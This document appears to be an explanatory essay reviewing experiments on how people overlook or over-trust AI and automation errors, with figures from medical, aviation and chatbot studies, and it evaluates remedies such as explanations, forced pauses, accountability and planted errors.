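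The writing experiment shows that being able to recognise errors isn't enough either. Participants rated their confidence in writing English at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and all of them noticed that the tool made language mistakes, but some flawed suggestions still got through. Because the errors appeared at random, participants could not have learned where to look and had to read every suggestion carefully. That kind of attention is hard to teach, and changing the tool or the way people work may improve it more than explanations would.

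A supervisor's own limits also affect which errors she should look for. The AI's error boundary shows where it is wrong, but she can improve on its work only where she is more likely than it is to be right. Bansal and colleagues note that a person and an AI system do best together when each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Suppose the agent makes as many errors in reading Polish contracts as in converting currencies. The analyst can check a conversion in a minute, but she can't read the contracts, so if she reviews them, the company pays for a check that has almost no chance of finding an error. People also don't always know their own limits. The writing experiment recruited only people who used English daily, but even a daily user who doesn't know a grammatical rule won't notice when a suggestion breaks it.

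Knowledge of how the tool works may become more useful when the other kinds of knowledge are out of date or missing. After an update, the analyst's list of known failures is partly out of date, and with an entirely new tool she has no list. She can still work out likely failures from how the tool works. For example, the agent may lose instructions in long jobs because its context window is limited, and its own summary may be unreliable because of the way it generates text. These are also structural facts, but unlike those in the writing experiment's video, each gives her something to check. Whether people who learn such facts catch more errors remains to be tested. Ideally, an experiment would give one group these facts, another a list of known failures and a third both, and then change the model halfway through.

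## Experiments on complacency and overreliance

Psychologists have measured lapses like those in the writing experiment since the early 1990s, first with cockpit instruments and later with medical advice and chatbots. People in these experiments often miss a large share of the machine's errors. It is harder to say how many of those misses the machine causes, because people also make mistakes when they work alone, and some well-known studies did not measure how often.

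### A steady machine and a busy operator

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers three tasks in a flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed the fuel supply by hand, and monitored an automatic system that watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, and the volunteers were supposed to notice and step in.

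Some volunteers used a system whose reliability stayed constant, and they caught about a third of its failures. Others used a system that alternated between correcting about seven in eight faults and correcting little more than half, and they caught about four-fifths of its failures.

In a second experiment, volunteers monitored the same gauges with nothing else to do, and the gap between constant and variable reliability disappeared. A steady record alone did not make people stop watching. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention, though some of that neglect may have been sensible in the way Moray and Inagaki described. The analyst is closer to the first experiment if she answers email while her agent runs, and to the second if she closes everything else to read the draft.

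Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a similar simulation in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, but also tested students who had the gauges without an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. Both groups could see the same gauges, so nearly all of these omission errors came from having the aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

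*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and her colleagues as arguing that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". The students' results fit this explanation, but they can't show what the students were thinking, and a student might have looked at the gauge and trusted the aid over it.

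### How to measure overreliance

The students without an aid provided an unaided baseline, a measure of how people do on the same task without the machine. To measure overreliance properly, researchers need this baseline and separate scores for the items the AI got right and those it got wrong. Suppose people have to find the correct value of 100 figures, and the AI is right about 80. The numbers in the table are invented.

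| Items | Correct without the AI | Correct with the AI | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 where the AI is right | 56 (70%) | 76 (95%) | 20 more correct |
| 20 where the AI is wrong | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) | 5 fewer correct |
| All 100 | 66 | 81 | 15 more correct |

The bottom row shows a success overall, but people did worse on the 20 figures where the AI needed correcting. Readers would not see this in a study that published only the total.

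A researcher could also overstate the harm. People using the AI got 15 of the 20 figures wrong, but they would have got ten of those wrong anyway, so the AI's advice added five errors. Comparing people's 95% accuracy when the AI was right with their 25% accuracy when it was wrong would be even more misleading. Only 25 points of that 70-point gap are harm from wrong advice. Another 25 are help from right advice, and the remaining 20 arise because the figures the AI gets wrong are also harder for people.

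Even with a baseline, it may be unclear why someone made a mistake. A person who accepts a wrong figure may have ignored evidence against it, or may not have known enough to recognise that evidence.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experiment did not measure how well the radiologists read X-rays without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of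 X-rays that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both columns show readings made with advice, so the differences between them combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Still, the inexperienced radiologists were right only one time in five when the suggestion was wrong, which is so low that the suggestions probably explain much of it. The study predates the widespread use of language models in medicine, and the advice did not come from an actual product.

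A smaller experiment does include an unaided baseline. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These were omission errors like those in the flight simulation. The readers had the skill to find most of these cancers, since they found them when working alone. However, the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate.

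Language models offer a different kind of advice, because they give reasons for a diagnosis in fluent prose and a doctor can choose whether to consult them. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial of how doctors respond when such advice is wrong. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available alongside ordinary medical sources.

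Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT's original recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

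These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large, roughly 37 points for the leading diagnosis. But part of that gap comes from the good advice that only the comparison group received in those cases. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice, but it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

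Members of the same group, including Sheikh and Alizai, have since run a trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The resulting paper, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is mainly about a remedy.

### An AI that makes its own mistakes

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to notice than those an AI system makes itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this problem. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which GPT-4o voiced from written case histories. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without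 showing the doctor anything.

A doctor and an AI can make the same mistake independently, for instance because a rare disease looks like a common one. The hidden suggestions let the researchers estimate how often that happens, by comparing the doctor's first diagnosis with a suggestion the doctor never saw. The table's totals for right suggestions are the total number of consultations minus the number of wrong suggestions.

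| AI's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis matched it when visible | Matched it when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 57% of cases if they saw its suggestion and in 40% if it was hidden, so they would apparently have made many of these errors anyway. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, p = 0.09). The data are therefore compatible with anything from no harm to a great deal of harm, and the researchers reasonably call the result a possible sign of overreliance.

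A rough estimate from the published totals for the same consultations suggests that when the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was right in about six of 51 cases with the AI's suggestion on screen and about 14 of 47 with it hidden. The difference is worrying, but the numbers are small and the study was not designed to test it.

Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without, after adjustment. Consultations with the AI took about 11% longer. The researchers had chosen difficult cases and did not allow the doctors to look anything up, so the benefit might be smaller in everyday practice. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations, although the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which came from assisted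 consultations.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a larger simulation in which 223 health professionals diagnosed less accurately when the AI's recommendation was wrong than they did without AI.

In one experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the way people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure. A supervisor still has to be more critical of an agent's draft than she would be of an expert's opinion.

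### General questions and lay people

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested more than 420 people recruited online on general knowledge, reading long texts, fact-checking and detecting deception. Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. On the main set of questions, the AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

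The researchers then picked the questions on which the model was least confident, because a person should have the most to add there. Some participants answered these alone. Others first saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions in the final comparison, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without the model's answers to 38.3% with them, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

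Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where seeing its answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The model was wrong on about 62% of the questions, so the two gains contribute about 6.6 and 3.3 points respectively to the total improvement of 9.9 points.

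Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as overreliance. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't fully establish it. When the model was wrong, people did neither better nor worse than the unaided baseline, and the questions may simply have been too hard for them. The researchers' reading of individual answers gives the interpretation more support. On tedious tasks, some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. People also focused on the model's first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

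The same experiment shows that a supervisor may be able to correct few of a model's errors. The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions, but questions that it got wrong and people got right made up only 8.9% of the total. On roughly seven in ten of the model's errors, the participants' majority answer was also wrong, so perfect vigilance would not have helped. The participants were lay people, and some of the questions were written for specialists. The analyst knows far more about freight than they knew about most of their questions, so she should be able to correct a larger share of her agent's mistakes.

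### What overreliance looks like on the screen

Studies that score only the final answer can't show what people were doing when they missed an error. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 participants, mostly students, as they worked with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants had 15 minutes for each task:

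- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The chatbot gave a plausible but incorrect ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The researchers had given the chatbot 11 altered facts to include.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

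The researchers also instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. For the ranking task, they measured overreliance as the difference between a participant's scores with and without the chatbot. For the other two tasks, they counted how many planted errors remained in the participant's answer.

Participants who kept more of the errors in their trip plans typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the ranking task, participants who relied heavily on the chatbot switched between it and the task page three or four times in ten seconds, placing one item after each look. Those who relied on it less read its answer and then ranked the items themselves.

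Participants who avoided the errors also tended to read the task page before they used the chatbot. One of them told the researchers, "I had a rough outline in my mind". The analyst similarly lists the routes and months before she opens the draft.

Other people did have doubts. They paused for a long time on the ranking page, asked the chatbot a question, and then accepted its wrong answer. Hesitating didn't help them because they consulted the same chatbot that had made the mistake. The researchers found this pattern in only nine recordings, so it may not be common.

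These are correlations, and some are almost inevitable, since anyone who pastes whole paragraphs from a text full of planted errors will end up with more of them. Software sorted short stretches of recorded activity into 154 groups, but only 18 both passed the researchers' reliability tests and were associated with clearly high or low overreliance. Counting surviving errors is also an imperfect measure, because a participant who wrote a very short summary would keep few errors without having checked anything. Liu and colleagues see the patterns as a step towards software that detects overreliance as it happens, which would require tests on new people and tasks.

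### Expertise, workload, time pressure and early success

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones but still misread more than half of those X-rays. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI outputs more often than others. Experts may trust the machine less, or they may know enough to see that it is wrong, and these studies don't separate the two explanations.

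Experts also have less to gain from an AI's help. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the doctors who did worst unaided improved by about 35 percentage points with the assistant, while the best showed no clear change. Accuracy rose by about 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases but fell by about 8 in the easiest. This drop suggests that an AI can lead people to abandon correct answers they would have reached alone, which matters because supervisors may be less careful when checking easy work.

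But the researchers rightly treat these results as tentative, because they used the unaided consultations both to classify doctors and cases and to measure the AI's effect. A doctor who was merely unlucky in those consultations would have been classified as weak and then seemed to improve with the AI. The same distortion affects the comparison of hard and easy cases.

The evidence on workload comes mainly from the flight simulation, where having competing tasks changed the results. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the AI appeared to help doctors less when they had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but the result was not significant. That study also measured repeated work rather than simultaneous tasks, and office work can involve either.

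The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that found automation bias was more common when people had to decide quickly. People also defer more when a claim is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The two are related, because someone with ten minutes can't do a check that takes an hour. Liu and colleagues set their time limits so that participants would need the chatbot to finish. Some of the overreliance they measured may therefore have come from the deadline, but they couldn't tell how much without a group that had unlimited time.

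Researchers often suspect that early good performance makes people too trusting. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were deliberately correct to build trust. But no group of radiologists saw errors from the start, so the experiment can't show whether the good start mattered. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis* describes a study that did vary the order of correct and incorrect suggestions. The order made no difference to how readily doctors accepted later suggestions. This is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions over a handful of cases, but we can infer little from it about an analyst whose agent has been right for six months.

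### Rejecting advice that was right

People in these experiments also rejected good advice, though this gets less attention than their acceptance of wrong advice. In 16 of the 89 consultations (18%) where the Madrid assistant displayed a correct main suggestion, the doctor put a different diagnosis first. Some of those doctors may have listed the correct diagnosis second or third, which would do less harm than leaving it out.

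Underreliance may also help explain why access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one experiment. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases using either ordinary reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 should have scored much higher if they had seen answers that good and adopted them.

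However, the doctors may not have seen the same answers the researchers got when they tested the model alone. Doctors who asked vague questions could have received worse ones. Other possible explanations include doctors anchoring on their first idea or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not measure which of these happened, so it is only suggestive evidence of underreliance.

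The invented example with 100 figures shows why it matters if people also reject correct answers from the AI. Suppose a warning about the AI's mistakes makes people suspicious enough to recover all five of the correct answers they had lost to wrong advice. But they also reject eight correct answers they used to accept and replace them with wrong ones, so they finish with 78 correct figures instead of 81. The warning could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it creates.

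### How far these figures apply to work

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are in most work with a good AI tool, because researchers would learn almost nothing from a session with one mistake per thousand answers.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 X-rays, after ten with correct advice |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases in the group with planted errors |
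| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations with visible suggestions |
| Xu and colleagues | About 62% of the low-confidence questions |

The results could overstate or understate the share of errors that supervisors miss at work. Because of the low-prevalence effect, supervisors who rarely meet an error might miss a larger share than participants did. But a doctor with a real patient has a stronger reason to check again than a volunteer, who harms nobody by accepting a wrong diagnosis. Participants also had to judge unfamiliar cases without asking a colleague or returning to the problem the next day.

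Participants also spent only an hour or two with a system they had never used before, and usually nobody told them which answers had been wrong, so they had little chance to learn its error boundary the way players of the Marvin game did. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found the same limitation across 140 studies of medical AI, which mostly measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Only 86 of the 140 compared people working with AI to people working alone.

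The participants in these experiments also judged only a rating, a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer, each of which they could take in at once. None of them supervised an agent through a long job. The analyst has to judge a ten-page report in which an early mistake may have affected everything after it. Based on the experiments, she will probably miss some errors she could have found by herself, but we can't estimate the percentage from them.

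Figures from real care are scarce. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (heart traces) that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs. They failed much less often than the participants in the mammography experiment, perhaps because real consequences made them more careful, or because a misread heart trace is easier to recognise than a wrongly rated X-ray.

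## Trials of ways to make supervisors catch more errors

Employers can try to reduce these misses by changing what the tool shows, when it shows it, or what happens to someone who approves a mistake. Researchers have tested explanations, enforced pauses and accountability in controlled experiments. Other remedies rest on theory, practice in other fields or expert advice. All of them have drawbacks. They usually take up more of the supervisor's time, and some also lead people to reject correct answers.

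### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who see an AI's reasons for its answer can notice when those reasons are bad. Its 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were, so they could improve their results by correcting it. Everyone who had the AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a written argument for an answer.

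On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on this task, where accuracy was 88%, or on the other two. Explanations often made people more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes without help.

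Explanations written by human experts didn't bring a significant gain either. Another version also explained the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with those low-confidence recommendations less often, but they weren't significantly more accurate, since someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a sample of their accounts of how they worked, 138 mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to validate the AI's reasoning.

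Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They think people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer, so an explanation should help if checking with it takes much less effort than redoing the task.

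In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation for a suggestion was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The drawn route measurably reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, which were laborious to solve by hand, but not in small or medium ones. When the route was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong exits. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

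The two sets of results are consistent, because a written argument about a logic puzzle takes nearly as long to check as the puzzle takes to solve. But the researchers made sure that the maze explanation for every wrong exit showed a route that visibly broke the rules. A language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong figure, which makes the error harder to catch.

For the analyst, a paragraph explaining why costs rose is like the list of directions. A link beside each figure that opens the invoices behind it is the closest equivalent to the drawn route. With the link, she can check a total in a minute instead of rebuilding it, but she won't see an invoice that never arrived.

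### Thinking before the answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine and tested it with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the main ingredient.

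Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, and some of these were also told how confident it was. The rest used one of three forcing functions, which made them give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or press a button to ask for it.

The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

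| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing people to think first more than tripled their share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. This may be because they also turned down some good suggestions, as the bottom row suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe the result as less reliance on both wrong and right advice.

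Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. In this experiment, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If the effects were the same for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. It would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

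That may be too pessimistic for office work. The loss of 5 points is a rough estimate, and a participant who rejected a good suggestion usually ended up with a wrong answer. An analyst who doubts a correct figure can look it up and confirm it, so she loses time but not accuracy. Still, a 30-second wait before each of 1,000 outputs adds up to more than eight hours.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting. A separate reason to answer first is that people tend to stay close to the AI's answer once they have seen it. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the recommendation after deciding for themselves.

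Recording a full judgement first is practical for a diagnosis or a rating, which takes a few minutes. For a ten-page report, it would mean doing the job twice. The analyst could instead write down what she expects on a few points, such as which three routes cost the most and whether March was more expensive than February, and then check the draft for differences. This takes less time than the method the experiment tested, but it may also be less effective.

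People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate explanations. Participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published by Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users typically abandon tools that demand mental effort, although professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept them. Forcing also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking gave a fully correct replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For people who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, not a significant difference.

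When an AI assistant drafts a long document, a supervisor can pause at a better point, because she can examine its plan before it starts writing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests the method at this stage and measures its effects on trust, overreliance and people's sense of thinking critically. The trial with 72 doctors extends this research to a current model, ChatGPT-5.1, using behavioural nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented.

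### Confidence displays and highlighted passages

A supervisor with limited time would like the tool to flag the parts she should check. In the beer and book experiment, 24 people described setting their own threshold for the AI's confidence, typically between 80% and 100%, above which they were more likely to accept its answer. Such a rule saves effort, but it misses errors the AI makes with high confidence.

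We can't tell from that experiment how much the confidence figures helped, because everyone who had the AI saw them. The meal experiment tested this more directly by showing one group the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

Confidence figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers marked 90% certain are right. A language model calculates a probability for each token, and software can use these probabilities to highlight doubtful passages. But they measure how likely each token is to come next, not whether the statement is true. The software may therefore highlight a correct fuel total because many other numbers could have followed the same words, and miss a wrong total copied exactly from a faulty database.

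Suppose a report contains 200 figures, four of them wrong, and the software highlights 20, including three of the wrong ones. An analyst who checks only the highlighted figures finds three errors with a tenth of the work of checking them all. If the highlights include only one of the errors, she finds one and may trust the other three because they aren't highlighted. She can estimate how many errors the software misses by also checking a random sample of the unhighlighted figures.

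### Making someone answerable

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to defend what they approved. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) examined this in six experiments with 1,370 participants. They concluded that a lack of accountability for monitoring is the main cause of AI complacency, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two were accurate, one wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and one promised free shipping on every order when the offer applied only above $50. The researchers told some participants that they had to verify everything thoroughly, send it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the others that basic verification was enough and that nobody would review the posts.

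People who felt less accountable rated themselves as more complacent. Those who rated themselves as more complacent were more likely to approve the false posts, but not significantly more likely to approve the accurate ones. This suggests that less complacent participants were telling accurate posts from false ones instead of rejecting more of everything.

However, the analysis appears to use how accountable people said they felt rather than which instructions they received. Only the instructions were assigned at random, and a conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions are. Feeling less accountable had no significant direct link with approving either false post, only an indirect one through self-rated complacency. For the shipping post, the direct estimate was in the opposite direction to the indirect one, and larger.

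The word "primary" is also hard to justify. In the fifth experiment, feelings of accountability explained about 4% of the variation in complacency. Adding a measure of overreliance raised the share to 15%. The accountable group was also told both that a manager would review their work and that they should verify it thoroughly, so the instruction to verify might have caused some of the effect.

The second experiment is more relevant to real jobs because all 160 participants worked in retail. They reviewed an AI-written summary of customer feedback that included the claim that customers liked the colour options, although no review mentioned colours. The pattern was similar to that in the first experiment, and experience in retail made no significant difference to complacency.

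The last experiment compared two kinds of accountability. Participants handled a warranty claim for a television, and the AI had drafted a letter that wrongly blamed the customer's power supply. More complacent participants were more inclined to trust the letter if they expected to be evaluated on whether they had followed the procedure, but complacency made no significant difference among those who expected to be evaluated on the result. A manager who later checks whether the customer got the right answer may therefore give more protection than a completed checklist.

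In practice, judging supervisors by results becomes harder as the tool improves, because careless approvals nearly always turn out well. Bastani and Cachon described this problem, which doesn't arise in an experiment where every participant comes across a wrong letter within minutes. An employer could deal with it by having a second person examine a few approvals at random and ask the supervisor to show the evidence for them. The main drawback is the time this takes the second person.

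Making supervisors more accountable may be the wrong remedy for those who already distrust the tool. Communications of the ACM mentions work led by the psychologist Susanne Gaube in which experienced users could distrust AI output too much. Such supervisors might respond by redoing sound work.

### Planted errors

Airports use software that adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. Screeners see targets more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Managers can also measure vigilance directly by counting how many of these images screeners miss.

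An employer could do the same with AI output by changing a few figures before the supervisor reads them. This would measure the supervisor's detection rate, which offices usually don't know. Suppose the analyst's team reviews 1,000 route summaries containing 50 planted errors and finds 30 of them, a detection rate of 60%. If the team also found 12 genuine errors, there were probably about 20 in total (12 ÷ 0.6), so it missed about eight.

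With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%, which would mean that between about four and 14 genuine errors escaped. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as the genuine ones. If the software only changes digits but the agent's real errors are omitted routes, the team may score well on the test and still miss the omissions.

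Many of the experiments on overreliance contained planted errors, including the altered facts in the chatbot's article summary and the flawed diagnoses that doctors received, but the researchers used them to measure people, not to train them. To test planted errors as a remedy, a trial has to compare supervisors who regularly meet planted errors with supervisors who don't, and count the genuine errors each group catches. Yin and colleagues' argument for paying people to find planted errors is a mathematical result about incentives and doesn't show whether people's attention improves.

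At six minutes per summary, the team spends five hours on the 50 with planted errors, and someone has to make sure that none of these reaches a customer. Seeing errors more often may also make people report more false alarms, so a fair trial would count the correct figures that supervisors reject.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system can check every output without getting bored, but it catches fewer errors if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it catches 60% of the 20 errors in 1,000 summaries, eight remain, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 errors come from a gap in a database that both systems use, and the second system detects none of those. If it still catches 60% of the other ten, 14 errors remain.

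| | Errors caught by the second AI | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The systems fail independently | 12 | 8 |
| Half the errors have a shared cause | 6 | 14 |

Two models from different companies may still make the same errors if they learned from similar text or received the same ambiguous instruction. Giving the second system different evidence may help more than using a different model. If the first system works from the database and the second from the hauliers' invoices, the second may find the gap. Like a person, the second system should also form its answer before it sees the first system's reasoning, and for the same reason.

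False alarms are the other drawback. If the second system wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct summaries, it produces 49 false flags. In the case with a shared cause, only six of its 55 flags, about one in nine, are correct. A supervisor who reads only those 55 summaries saves a lot of time, but she misses the 14 errors that the second system didn't flag. After several false flags, she may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

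An automated reviewer's verdict is also AI output and can be wrong. The judge in *HalluHard* sometimes disagreed with human readers. Before relying on such a reviewer, the analyst could run it on old reports whose errors she already knows, to see which ones it catches and what it flags by mistake.

### Workload, rotation and approval requests

Le and Kunz tested workload in their fourth experiment, in which participants processed a refund using an AI-written report that failed to mention a missing charger. Some participants read that they also had several urgent tasks, and some received a much more detailed procedure. The link between feeling unaccountable and being complacent was strongest when the workload was high and the procedure seemed complicated. A heavy workload by itself had almost no effect on how complacent people said they were. But these participants only read that they were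 busy, whereas the volunteers in the flight simulation actually had other tasks to do, and they missed more failures.

In the fifth experiment, when participants believed that their work was closely tied to that of colleagues, the more complacent ones were less willing to check the AI's output. Among those who believed that they worked alone, complacency made no significant difference. One possible reason is that people in a team expect somebody else to notice errors. If so, a second reader adds less protection than expected unless each reader has a separate part to check.

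In iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency*, Le and Kunz advise employers to rotate responsibility for oversight, add review points, and give people fewer simultaneous tasks. Their experiments support only the advice about tasks, and only indirectly. Rotation makes sense because attention fades. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says, "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks." But a new supervisor doesn't know everything the previous one had learned, such as that one haulier's invoices are late.

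If an employer's tools produce more than the staff can properly check, the employer has to hire more people, review a sample or accept shallower checks. A fixed limit on volume makes that choice explicit instead of leaving the supervisor to make it alone, usually by hurrying.

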